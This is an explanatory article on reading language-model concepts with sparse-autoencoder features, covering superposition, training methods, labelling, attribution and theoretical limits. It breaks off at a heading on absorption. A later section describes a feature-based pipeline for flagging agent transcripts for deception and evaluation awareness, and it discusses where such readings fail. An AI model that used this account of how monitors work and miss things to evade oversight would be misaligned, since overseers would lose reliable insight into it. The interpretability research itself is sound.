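# Reading a language model's concepts with sparse-autoencoder features

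## Activations, concepts and why single neurons are hard to read

A large language model takes in text and produces a continuation one piece at a time, computing a great many numbers along the way. Engineers design the training procedure, but nobody decides in advance what any of those numbers will represent. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work this out after training. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. Since 2023, one of the field's main tools has been the sparse autoencoder, a small second network that rewrites a model's internal numbers as a short list of active units, called features. Many features match concepts a person can name, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, a security flaw in a piece of code, or deception.

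A language model's output does not always show how the model produced it, so people who train, test or rely on these models would also like a list of the concepts involved as the model writes. How much to trust such a list depends first on what the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, are and on what it could mean for a concept to be "in" them.

### One sentence through a transformer

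Most current language models are transformers. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, which answered "Austin".

The first step splits the text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters. The eight words here make roughly eight tokens. A lookup table then converts each token to a list of numbers, so "Dallas" gets the same list wherever it appears. The lists then pass through a stack of paired layers. In each pair, an attention layer moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer processes each token's list separately. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96 such pairs.

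No layer replaces the list it receives. Each one reads the list, computes something from it and adds the result back in, so that the list at any token is a running total. This total is the residual stream. After *L* pairs of layers it equals

x_L = x_0 + (a_1 + m_1) + (a_2 + m_2) + … + (a_L + m_L),

where x_0 is the list from the lookup table and a and m are what the attention and MLP layers added. The list of numbers at one layer for one token is an activation. A model with fifty pairs of layers therefore produces about four hundred residual-stream activations for our eight-token prompt, and anyone who reports what the model "was representing" has to say which of them they looked at. Only one leads directly to the answer. A final multiplication turns the last activation at the last token, "is", into a score for every possible next token, and "Austin" gets the highest. Whatever the model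 has taken from the word "Dallas" must have reached that position by then, and attention is the only way for it to get there.

A list of two numbers is a point on a sheet of paper, and a list of three is a point in a room. An activation is a longer list, so it is a point in a space with one dimension for each entry. Small models have hundreds of these dimensions, and large ones have up to tens of thousands. Length, angle and direction have the same formulas there as on paper, but our intuition about how much room such a space contains is wrong.

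### Concepts as directions

Most attempts to read activations are based on the linear representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, and the concept's strength is how far the activation extends along that direction.

On paper it looks like this. Put the origin in the middle of the sheet, let "Texas" point east and let "a capital city is wanted" point north. An activation three units east and one unit north then holds a good deal of Texas and a little of the request for a capital. A layer that has picked up "Dallas" can record the state by adding a step east. A later layer can find out how much Texas there is by measuring the eastward distance alone, whatever the position north or south. In general, if the concepts have directions W_1, W_2 and so on, each of length one, and are present with strengths x_1, x_2 and so on, the activation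 is

x_1·W_1 + x_2·W_2 + …

and the dot product of the activation with W_1 gives back x_1. The recovery is exact only if the directions stand at right angles to each other.

There are reasons to expect networks to store concepts as directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that additions and weighted sums make up the vast majority of a network's computation. The next layer can therefore extract a concept stored as a direction in a single step, while a more tangled format would take several. Language models from 2013 also provide evidence. In those models, subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gave numbers close to those for "queen".

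That result is a little less impressive than its fame suggests. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note that one well-known set of word representations scored 75% on the analogy test of its day but under 30% on a larger one. They also distinguish two claims that often share a name. The strong version, that networks represent every concept they use as a direction, appears to be false. Some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which suits a repeating sequence but can't be captured by a single line, and several models place the numbers in two-digit sums on a spiral. The weak version, that networks represent some concepts as directions, has plenty of support, but it is nearly impossible to refute because any counterexample can be excluded from the "some". Lee and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is testable only for a specified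 concept, model, layer and body of text.

When a search for a concept in a network's activations fails, the network may represent the same information in different terms. Researchers trained a small network on records of the board game Othello, then looked for the state of the board in its activations. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers fitted to labelled activations to detect one chosen property. Probes for "black piece" and "white piece" were only 62 to 75% accurate, while probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99% by the fourth of seven layers. The network was tracking the board from the point of view of the player about to move.

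### Reading neurons one at a time

An older and more obvious approach was to read individual neurons instead of directions. A neuron in a transformer is one unit inside an MLP layer. It takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function to get a single number, its level of activity. It then adds a fixed list of numbers, scaled by that level, to the residual stream. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions.

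Individual neurons are more likely to represent concepts than individual entries of the residual stream. If we rotated the whole residual stream space and adjusted the weights to match, the model would behave identically, so there is no particular reason for any single entry to represent a concept. Neurons can't generally be rotated this way without changing the model's behavior, because the non-linear function acts on each one separately. This gives us some reason to expect training to align concepts with individual neurons.

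Some neurons in image models respond to curves and little else. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several things with no evident connection. The most famous example, from an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models looked even harder to interpret. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls two measurements from 2023. In one, a rater scored neurons from a small language model on a scale up to 14, and the median neuron got 0, which meant the rater could form no hypothesis about it. In the other, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

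This is a serious obstacle to listing a model's concepts. If a neuron is active for both cats and cars, its activity doesn't show which of the two is present. But whether the things a neuron responds to seem unrelated depends partly on whether one looks at its inputs or at its effect on the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in a Llama model from Meta that is active for a question about password-cracking software and for one about the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the same next word, "John" (the software is called John the Ripper).

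Most of the field explains polysemanticity by superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. The idea was already in circulation when "Toy Models of Superposition" (Elhage et al., 2022) demonstrated it in tiny networks trained on artificial data. Each network had to compress five invented properties, of unequal importance, into two numbers and then recover all five. The result depended on how often each property was absent. When all five were usually present, the network kept only the two most important, in directions at right angles. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs, with the two directions in each pair opposite each other. At 90%, it kept all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon.

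Neighbouring corners of a pentagon are 72 degrees apart as seen from the centre. If one property is present at strength 1, a measurement along either neighbouring corner gives 0.31 instead of zero, and a measurement along either of the two far corners gives −0.81. These false readings are called interference. The network can remove them by treating negative values as zero and ignoring small positive ones. But if two properties on non-neighbouring corners are present at once, each reads only 0.19, while the absent property between them reads 0.62, higher than either of the two that are present. The scheme is therefore useful only if properties rarely occur together, which is why the packing appeared as the properties became sparse.

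Large models have far more dimensions. A space of *n* dimensions has only *n* directions at exact right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with *n*, so the interference between any two can be small. Most concepts are also absent from most text. Few sentences mention Dallas, and fewer mention both Dallas and the Gospels. If real models take advantage of this, we should expect polysemantic neurons, because there are more concepts than neurons and each neuron has to help represent several. However, Elhage and colleagues themselves called it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and Cammarata now rejects superposition as the cause of polysemantic neurons.

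Under this hypothesis, concepts lie along directions that match no neuron, so researchers began looking for those directions. A sparse autoencoder is a tool for finding them. In an early success in 2023, researchers used one to split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. According to Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, a human rater who did not know which were which found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons.

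### Decoded, used, acted on

Suppose somebody has found a direction for "Texas" and sees that the activation extends along it while the model reads the Dallas prompt. The question of whether the model is representing Texas can mean at least three things, and the answer can be different for each.

Saying that an activation represents Texas can mean that an observer can decode Texas from it. Lee and colleagues define this sense precisely. There must be a matrix of weights W and an offset b such that W·(activation) + b matches the correct label, over a stated body of text, with an average error below a stated tolerance. An activation can meet this definition even if the model doesn't use the decoded information to produce its output.

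It can also mean that later layers use the information. Researchers test this by altering the activation and checking whether the output changes in the corresponding way. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for Texas on the Dallas prompt and switched on those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024) uses prompts of this type and separately measures how often a model recalls the unstated middle term and how often it uses that term to reach the answer.

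Finally, one may want to know which of the concepts a model represents and could use account for what it did in a particular case. Lindsey and colleagues found two parallel routes from Dallas to Austin, one through Texas and a shortcut that skips the state. Replacing Texas with California shows that the route through Texas is strong enough to change the answer, but not how much that route contributed to the original "Austin". This gap would matter more if a model refused a request while its activations held both "dangerous chemical" and "being tested", each of which can affect what it writes. A safety evaluator would want to know which concept caused the refusal, and could not tell from a list containing both.

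For decoding, the basic test is accuracy on labelled text not used to find the direction, together with a control. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) explain why the control is needed in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. Their title refers to a 2009 study in which standard brain-scan analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. They warn that probes and sparse autoencoders can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are still random. A method that finds as much in an untrained network as in a trained one has not found anything the model learned.

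To show that a model uses a direction, researchers have to intervene on it by removing it, adding it or swapping it for another. Decoding a concept from the direction is not enough, however accurate the decoding. Interventions can also mislead, because a strong enough one will change almost any output. In some of their swaps, Lindsey and colleagues had to inject the new concept at greater strength, notably when it was not an American state, and they suggest that such concepts fit the model's existing mechanisms less naturally. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applied both kinds of test to descriptions that GPT-4 had written for neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. Even the most confident descriptions had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect on the concepts named.

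To learn what a model is acting on, we need to know how its concepts connect as well as which concepts are present. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) illustrates this with a medical prompt from Lindsey and colleagues about a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure and a headache. Claude 3.5 Haiku suggested asking about visual disturbances, which it could have reached through something like a diagnosis or through a superficial association of words. An attribution graph distinguishes the two by showing which features activated which on the way from prompt to output. These features come from a relative of the sparse autoencoder. In this case, the graph was evidence for something like a diagnosis.

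Timing can also help. When the same model wrote a rhyming couplet, features for the closing word "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the second line had begun. Suppressing them there changed the ending, while suppressing them at other tokens had no effect. Repeating a test across prompts guards against relying on a lucky example. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) automated the grouping of features and recovered the middle step in 97 of 100 prompts about capitals. Evidence of this third kind is still the hardest to get. The graphs describe an approximate stand-in for the model, so every route they show needs to be checked by intervening in the model itself. Lindsey and colleagues also report that the graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts tried.

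## How a reading is produced, step by step

A reading is the list of features active at one token, in one layer, with a strength and a label for each. To produce one, researchers train a sparse autoencoder on a model's activations, pass a single activation through it, and look up the labels that a person or another model has already written for the active features. The pass takes a couple of matrix multiplications, but training and labelling involve many choices that largely determine what the list can contain.

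### Two papers from 2023

The underlying problem, sparse dictionary learning, is older than language models. The task is to take many lists of numbers and find a large set of directions such that each list is close to a weighted sum of only a few of those directions. Bruno Olshausen and David Field worked on it in the 1990s as a model of how neurons in the brain might encode natural images. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, September 2023) applied the idea mainly to the residual streams of two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M.

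In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) used 8 billion activations to decompose the 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer into features. One of them scored both neurons and features for interpretability, and the median score out of 14 was 0 for neurons and 12 for features.

Bricken and colleagues first tried to avoid the problem by training models without superposition, but the neurons stayed polysemantic. A simple example shows why. Suppose a neuron can only be on or off, and the text contains four equally common situations, each with a different next token. If the neuron is on in only one situation, the model can predict that token perfectly but must split its probability evenly among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾·ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron is on in two situations, the model always splits its probability evenly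 between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, about 0.69. A neuron that is on in two situations gives the lower loss, so the disentangling has to come after training.

They also chose a weaker algorithm than they could have. One reason was that sparse autoencoders can easily handle billions of examples. The other was a worry that a more powerful method might recover information that the model itself cannot extract. A sparse autoencoder is built much like one of the model's own MLP layers. Judging only by this resemblance, the model can probably extract what the autoencoder finds in an activation.

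### Encoding and decoding

The encoder turns an activation x into one number per feature. The decoder turns those numbers back into an approximation of x, written x̂:

f(x) = σ(W_e·x + b_e)

x̂ = W_d·f(x) + b_d

W_e and W_d are tables of learned weights, and b_e and b_d are learned offsets. The activation function σ sets most of the numbers to zero. Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature, so the second line is a weighted sum of directions, which is the form activations take under the linear representation hypothesis. The full set of features is called the dictionary.

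Take an activation with three entries, (3, 0, 2), and a dictionary of three features: "bridge" with direction (1, 0, 0), "San Francisco" with direction (0, 1, 0) and "past tense" with direction (0, 0, 1). Let the encoder use the same directions as its weights, with no offsets, and let σ set anything below 0.5 to zero. The dot products are 3, 0 and 2. Two of them pass the threshold, so the reading is

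bridge 3, past tense 2.

The decoder computes 3·(1, 0, 0) + 2·(0, 0, 1) = (3, 0, 2), which matches the original exactly. If the activation had been (3, 0.4, 2), the reading would have been the same, with a reconstruction error of (0, 0.4, 0). The reading doesn't show whether those 0.4 units of San Francisco were noise or something the model would have used.

In a real dictionary the features far outnumber the dimensions, so their directions overlap. Suppose we add a fourth feature, "Golden Gate Bridge", halfway between "bridge" and "San Francisco" at (0.71, 0.71, 0). The activation (3, 0, 2) has a dot product of 2.1 with this direction, even though its "San Francisco" component is 0. With a threshold of 0.5, "Golden Gate Bridge" would appear in the reading by mistake. Giving the feature its own threshold of 2.5 keeps it off here, but it still turns on for the activation (2, 2, 0), where the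 dot product is 2.8.

The activation (2, 2, 0) can be rebuilt either from "Golden Gate Bridge" at 2.8 or from "bridge" and "San Francisco" together at 2 each. If all three features are active, the reconstruction is twice too large. The encoder can prevent this by using weights that differ from the features' directions. Weights of (1, −1, 0) for "bridge" give 0 on (2, 2, 0) but still give 3 on (3, 0, 2), and the reverse weights for "San Francisco" also keep it inactive on (2, 2, 0). The reading for (2, 2, 0) then lists "Golden Gate Bridge" but not "bridge" or "San Francisco". This is a small case of feature absorption, in which a general feature stays inactive because a more specific one is active in its place. Cunningham and colleagues used the same weights for the encoder and decoder, partly to save memory, while Bricken and colleagues trained a separate set for each.

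### Training, and three ways to keep the list short

To train the autoencoder, researchers run the language model over a large body of text, record its activations at a chosen layer, and adjust the autoencoder's weights to reduce a loss. The language model itself does not change. The loss usually has two parts:

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ·S(f)

The first term of the loss is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty S for using many features, weighted by λ. Without the penalty, an autoencoder with more features than dimensions could copy every activation perfectly even if its features meant nothing.

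The natural penalty is the number of active features, known as L0. But a count changes in jumps, so it gives no gradient for training to follow. The 2023 papers therefore used L1, the sum of the features' strengths. L1 pushes weak features to zero, but it also shrinks strong ones. For a single feature whose correct strength is a, the loss is (a − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = a − λ/2. With λ = 1, our reading of (3, 0, 2) becomes bridge 2.5, past tense 1.5. The total loss is 4.5, against 5 for the correct strengths, so training produces the wrong strengths. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used L1 on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model, and believed that shrinkage significantly harmed the result.

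The L1 penalty also has a loophole. Halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction halves the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by fixing each direction's length at one. Templeton and colleagues multiplied each strength by the length of its direction before adding up the penalty.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, dropped the penalty. Their TopK encoder, built at OpenAI, keeps the k largest numbers and sets the others to zero, and the loss is the reconstruction error alone. On (3, 0, 2), k = 2 gives the correct reading with no shrinkage, while k = 1 gives "bridge 3" and loses the past tense. Choosing k sets the length of the list directly, but the length is the same for a comma as for a dense technical term. A variant called BatchTopK instead sets the total number of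 features across many tokens, so the length can vary from token to token. TopK is still in use, for example in *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), a study of reasoning models that adopts it to avoid the shrinkage L1 causes.

The third version, JumpReLU, comes from *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024). It gives each feature its own learned threshold, as in the Golden Gate example, and leaves every number above the threshold unchanged. The older function, ReLU, only sets negative numbers to zero. To remove the false 2.1 under ReLU, the encoder would have to subtract at least 2.1 from every number, and subtracting 2.5 would reduce the genuine 2.8 to 0.3, whereas JumpReLU leaves it at 2.8.

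Rajamanoharan and colleagues also penalize the number of active features. Moving a threshold slightly usually changes nothing for a single activation, so it gives no gradient to train on. The average loss over many activations does change, because some of them lie close enough to the threshold to cross it. The researchers estimate the gradient from the activations within a narrow window around the threshold. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) points out that researchers can't set the number of active features in advance with this method, and that reaching a target number takes a lot of trial and error.

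On Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, JumpReLU reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK at the same sparsity, and often slightly better. Randomly chosen features from the two were about equally interpretable. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a public collection of dictionaries for the Gemma 2 models, uses JumpReLU. The main practical difference for someone looking at a reading is that an L1 dictionary understates feature strengths.

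In all versions, some features go dead and stop activating on any text. Bricken and colleagues periodically restarted dead features, aiming them at activations the autoencoder reconstructed poorly. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features were dead without countermeasures. They cut this to 7% in their largest dictionary by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that gives dead features something to reconstruct.

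People choose the layer, the text, the size of the dictionary and the target sparsity, and they have no measurement that identifies the right values. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single score to guide these choices but found none satisfactory, so they relied partly on inspecting features by eye. The choice of text affects which features the autoencoder learns. In *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025) mapped 16,384 Gemma Scope features and found a large share devoted to programming, which they attribute to the training data. Templeton and colleagues studied Claude 3 Sonnet, a chat model, but trained their autoencoders on text that contained no chat conversations.

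### A reading from Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues took the phrase "The Golden Gate Bridge" and listed the strongest middle-layer features at the token "Bridge". The strongest was a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge itself. The second was active on the word "bridge" in several languages, the third on words in phrases involving "Golden Gate", the fourth on "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and the fifth on landmarks such as Machu Picchu and Times Square.

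These entries overlap much more than those in the toy example. The top five all describe one bridge from slightly different angles. In these dictionaries an average token had up to 300 active features, so whoever presents a reading has to decide how many to list. The active features accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The rest is reconstruction error, which does not appear in the list.

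### Where the labels come from

Training yields numbered features without names. To name one, researchers collect the passages on which it is most active and look for what they have in common. They first did this by hand, but they use a language model for dictionaries with thousands or millions of features.

Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) describe a typical procedure in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*. They ran 1.7 million sentences through SmolLM2, a small open model, and kept the 16 strongest passages for each of 36,864 features. They marked the active token in each passage and had GPT5-mini write a short description. Many of the results are clear, such as one for keyboard shortcuts. Another combines file extensions, the M in "M.V.P." and the words "eyes", "dry" and "nasal". The instructions gave GPT5-mini no option of reporting that the passages had nothing in common, so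 even a feature with no clear meaning gets a description that looks like any other in a reading.

The strongest passages can also make a feature look more specific than it is. Bricken and colleagues noticed that many polysemantic neurons seem to have one meaning when only their strongest activity is examined, so they sampled passages across the whole range. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the text but 81% of the tokens on which their Arabic-script feature is active. That share rises from 25% where the feature is barely active to 98% where it is strongly active. A strong entry in a reading therefore deserves more trust than a weak one with the same label.

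A label can also be based on a feature's effects on the model's output. Multiplying the feature's direction by the model's output weights shows which next tokens it makes more likely. For the Arabic feature, these are mostly Arabic characters and fragments of them. Bricken and colleagues stress that the autoencoder never sees these effects in training, so they are separate evidence for the label when they match the passages.

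The method works only for some features. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) searched Gemma 2 dictionaries for features that push towards a coherent group of tokens, such as "cold", "frozen" and "freezer". They found that about a quarter of features did, though this figure depends on the cut-offs they chose. Removal tests confirmed that the effects were real. In 88 to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model, removing such a feature moved the score of its top token more than removing a comparison feature of similar size did. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no features in the earliest layers qualified, compared with more than half in the last, so the passages may be the only evidence available for a feature in an early layer.

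A careful human can often find a more accurate label by testing it on inputs that might contradict it. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that was active on a misspelled variable, "rihgt", in a Python function. The feature could have represented Python, typos, or typos in code. It was also active on similar bugs in two other programming languages, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. It was active on division by zero too, which involves no typo. The researchers labelled it "code error", but suspected that other features cover other kinds of error.

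### Scoring a label

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, treats a label as a hypothesis about when a feature will be active. On the survey's scale, a label has weak support if it rests only on selected passages, moderate support if it predicts the feature's activity on new text, and stronger support if its predictions also hold for near misses chosen to prove it wrong.

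The usual automated test follows this idea. One language model writes the label, and a second model sees only the label and some new text, and predicts how active the feature will be at each token. The score is the correlation between prediction and fact, so 1 is perfect and 0 means the label is no help. OpenAI researchers devised this test, known as simulation, for neurons, and Cunningham and colleagues took it over for features. They published the first five from one dictionary, in its arbitrary order, with labels by GPT-4 (shortened here):

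| Label | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of names, especially surnames | 0.33 |
| Actions by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter W and words beginning with it | 0.55 |
| The number 5 and, more weakly, some names and nouns | 0.57 |
| Legal terms and court cases | 0.19 |

The legal label sounds as sensible as the others but predicts rather little. Bricken and colleagues ran a similar test with Claude and added one for output words. In the added test, Claude used a feature's label to judge whether the feature makes a given token more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

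Simulation takes a lot of compute because the second model has to produce a number for every token. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced two tests that take less. In detection, the scoring model is given whole passages and predicts which ones activate the feature. In fuzzing, it is given passages with certain words marked and predicts whether the right words are marked. For a label about the tight end position in American football, the marks should be around "tight end", not around "about". *Semantic Regexes* (2025) uses a common setting for both tests: 50 activating passages and 50 random ones, each 32 tokens long, shown five at a time.

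A label that is too broad can still score well when tested on random passages. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" scores well because it fits every passage where the feature is active, and random passages seldom contain the word in other contexts, where the label would be wrong. They expect this problem to grow with larger dictionaries, whose features are more specific. Anyone who saw "stop" in a reading would then miss that the feature had detected a refusal to stop.

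The scores are also unstable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) rescored the same features while changing one thing at a time: the body of text, the random draw of passages, the model writing the labels, and the wording. For simulation on Pythia-160M, the draw alone accounted for 59% of the variance in scores, and the type of autoencoder for less than 7%. In three of the four tests, the ten best features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as expected by chance. Averages over a whole dictionary varied far less. A label's score on one draw is therefore poor grounds for trusting that label in a reading, though the average score is still informative about the dictionary.

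### Finding the features for a chosen concept

An evaluator often starts with a concept, such as "being tested", and wants to know which features to watch. The evaluator can search the feature labels, but any faults in the labels will affect the results. Another method is to look at the strongest features on a single relevant prompt, but Templeton and colleagues often found that these had to do with punctuation, grammar or particular words. They got better results by keeping only the features that were active on every prompt in one set and inactive on every prompt in a contrasting set.

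The contrast works best when the prompts in each pair differ only in the chosen concept. If "She crossed the bridge" gives our activation (3, 0, 2) and "She crossed the street" gives (0, 0, 2), subtracting the second from the first leaves 3 for bridge and cancels the past tense. If the second sentence had been "She crosses the street", with activation (0, 0, 0), the past tense would have remained after the subtraction and looked like a second bridge feature. Such unintended differences are harder to spot with "being tested", because a prompt that reveals a test may also be more artificial or more tightly specified than its partner, or may contain the word "test".

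Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the report that accompanied the model, describes doing this at scale. An automated pipeline built the pairs and picked out features for a preset list of concepts, including deception, distress and evaluation awareness (a model's representation that it is being tested). Staff then added features they had noticed in individual transcripts. These could include features for concepts nobody had thought to list, which matched pairs cannot find.

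### From one token to a whole transcript

An AI agent's transcript can be many thousands of tokens long, and each token has its own reading. Anthropic summarized these readings by keeping only each feature's strongest activation anywhere in the transcript. For example, if the activations of the bridge, San Francisco and past-tense features are (3, 0, 2), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 4, 0) at three tokens, the summary is (3, 4, 2). This summary doesn't show that the bridge and San Francisco features were active at different tokens.

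A feature's maximum activation over a transcript is useful for detecting rare events because a single token can raise it. For the same reason, the maximum tends to be higher in longer transcripts. If each token independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of pushing the feature above some level by accident, this will happen at least once in about 10% of 1,000-token transcripts and about 63% of 10,000-token transcripts.

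Anthropic flagged a transcript when a feature's maximum activation reached the top 1% of a comparison set, so roughly one ordinary transcript in a hundred gets flagged for each feature. Claude then sorted the flagged transcripts into groups. The pipeline discarded groups where the feature was active for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about deception or writing a story with a liar in it, and people reviewed the most worrying of the rest. People also used their judgement to choose the concepts and to decide which flagged behavior was a real concern.

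### Picking out the features that affect the output

Strength is a poor guide to importance. A feature can be very active and make no difference to the next token, while a weak one tips the choice. Researchers estimate the difference with a gradient, which measures how much a chosen output would change if each entry of the activation increased slightly. For a feature with strength f and direction d, and a gradient g, the estimate is

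attribution = f·(d·g)

The output is usually the gap between the scores of two candidate tokens. Suppose the model in our example is choosing between "was" and "is", and the gradient of that gap is (0.1, 2, 0.5). "Bridge" gets 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 and "past tense" gets 2 × 0.5 = 1, so the less active feature contributes more. "San Francisco" gets 0 × 2 = 0 because it is inactive, even though the output is very sensitive to it.

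Templeton and colleagues tried attribution on a prompt about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, comparing "Sacramento" with "Albany". The features that mattered included those for the Los Angeles Lakers and California, which were only the 70th and 97th most active across the prompt. As a check, they removed each active feature in turn and measured the change directly. The ten features whose removal had the largest effect included eight of the ten with the highest attribution, but only three of the ten most active. Attribution assumes that effects scale linearly, which is only approximately true, but one gradient covers every feature at once, while removal needs a separate run of the model for each one.

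Templeton and colleagues call this example somewhat cherry-picked, and the result depends on the comparison token. When that token is "Albany", the attribution identifies the features that made the model name one capital rather than another. With some other comparison tokens, the top features related more broadly to trivia questions and places, and the researchers suspect that these features were steering the model towards naming a city in the first place.

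## What theory says a dictionary can and cannot recover

A reading lists only features from the dictionary. If the dictionary's directions differ from those the model uses, the list can be wrong even when it reconstructs the activation perfectly, and training does not test for this error. Mathematical results show when the error can occur, as do small artificial examples in which researchers know the right answer because they chose it.

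### How many directions fit

A short proof shows that a high-dimensional space can hold far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions. If each entry of a direction in 4,096 dimensions is set to +1/64 or −1/64 at random, the direction has length exactly one. The dot product of two such directions is the average of 4,096 coin flips, each worth +1 or −1, and is usually within a few hundredths of zero. The chance that it lies further than 0.1 from zero is at most 2·e^(−20.48), or about 1 in 390 million. Twenty thousand directions make about 200 million pairs, so there is at least a roughly even chance that every pair's dot product is within 0.1 of zero. The same calculation in 8,192 dimensions gives about 550 million directions.

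Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, use this construction to study a harder requirement. They split the linear representation hypothesis into two claims: that an activation is a weighted sum of concept directions, and that a single dot product recovers each concept's strength. The second is harder to satisfy because small overlaps add up. If *k* concepts are present at strengths of at most 1, and no two directions overlap by more than μ, the error in a measured strength can reach about *k*·μ. To keep this error below 0.3 with a million concepts, their formula requires about 16,000 dimensions for five concepts present at once, 63,000 for ten, and 250,000 for twenty.

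The requirement grows with the square of *k*. Garg and colleagues also prove that no other arrangement does much better, since *m* concepts need at least on the order of (*k*²/log *k*)·log(*m*/*k*) dimensions. Adding an offset and a threshold to each measurement, as a sparse autoencoder's encoder does, doesn't help much. Classical results put the requirement at only about *k*·log(*m*/*k*) when the decoding method is unrestricted. An elaborate decoder could therefore find concepts in an activation that the model's next layer could not pick out in one step. Bricken and colleagues chose a weak encoder because of this concern.

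These bounds cover the worst combination of concepts. Overlaps of opposite sign usually cancel, so if 100 random directions are present at strength 1 in 4,096 dimensions, the typical false measurement is only about 0.16. A model can also give overlapping directions to concepts that rarely occur together. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) defines the interference between two features as their overlap multiplied by how often and how strongly they are active together. By this measure, two features that are never active together have zero interference, however similar their directions.

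The capacity result makes superposition plausible, but it doesn't show that real models use that capacity, or that a sparse autoencoder would find the feature directions if they did.

### Why good reconstruction is not enough

Suppose "bridge" and "San Francisco" always appear together and at equal strength in the training text. A dictionary with a separate feature for each and a dictionary with a single feature halfway between them can both rebuild every activation exactly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that if two concepts always occur together, no training objective based on reconstruction can reliably separate them without further assumptions. The sparsity penalty favors the single feature, even if the model stores the concepts separately.

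Even a fixed dictionary can allow more than one reading of the same activation. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives a classical condition that rules this out. The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent, meaning that one of them is a weighted sum of the others. If the spark is greater than 2*m*, an activation has at most one exact description using *m* features or fewer. In our toy dictionary, "Golden Gate Bridge" is a weighted sum of "bridge" and "San Francisco", so the spark is 3. An activation therefore has at most one exact description using a single feature, but may have more than one using two. Real readings contain dozens or hundreds of features, so the condition would require a spark more than twice that number.

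*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) describes two recent proofs that sparse autoencoders recover the true concepts under certain conditions. One requires extreme sparsity and concept directions whose dot products are zero or negative. The other analyses an approximation to the training loss that is accurate only when concepts are sparse enough. Language models may not meet these conditions. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that researchers poorly understand whether trained dictionaries satisfy the conditions for a unique answer, and that the usual encoder is probably too simple to compute the solutions that existing guarantees cover.

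A different description can also fit the same activations. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, describe an activation as a sum of pairs, each binding a content to a role. "The actor will see the chef" becomes actor-as-subject, see-as-verb and chef-as-object. On sentences of this form, the pairs accounted for over 60% of the variance in the activations of three language models. Zhang and McCoy also built sparse autoencoders from such pairs, and these performed about as well as ordinary ones. Someone who reads only "actor, see, chef" from a dictionary's features can't tell who sees whom, unless the dictionary has separate features for actors as subjects and actors as objects.

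### Absorption

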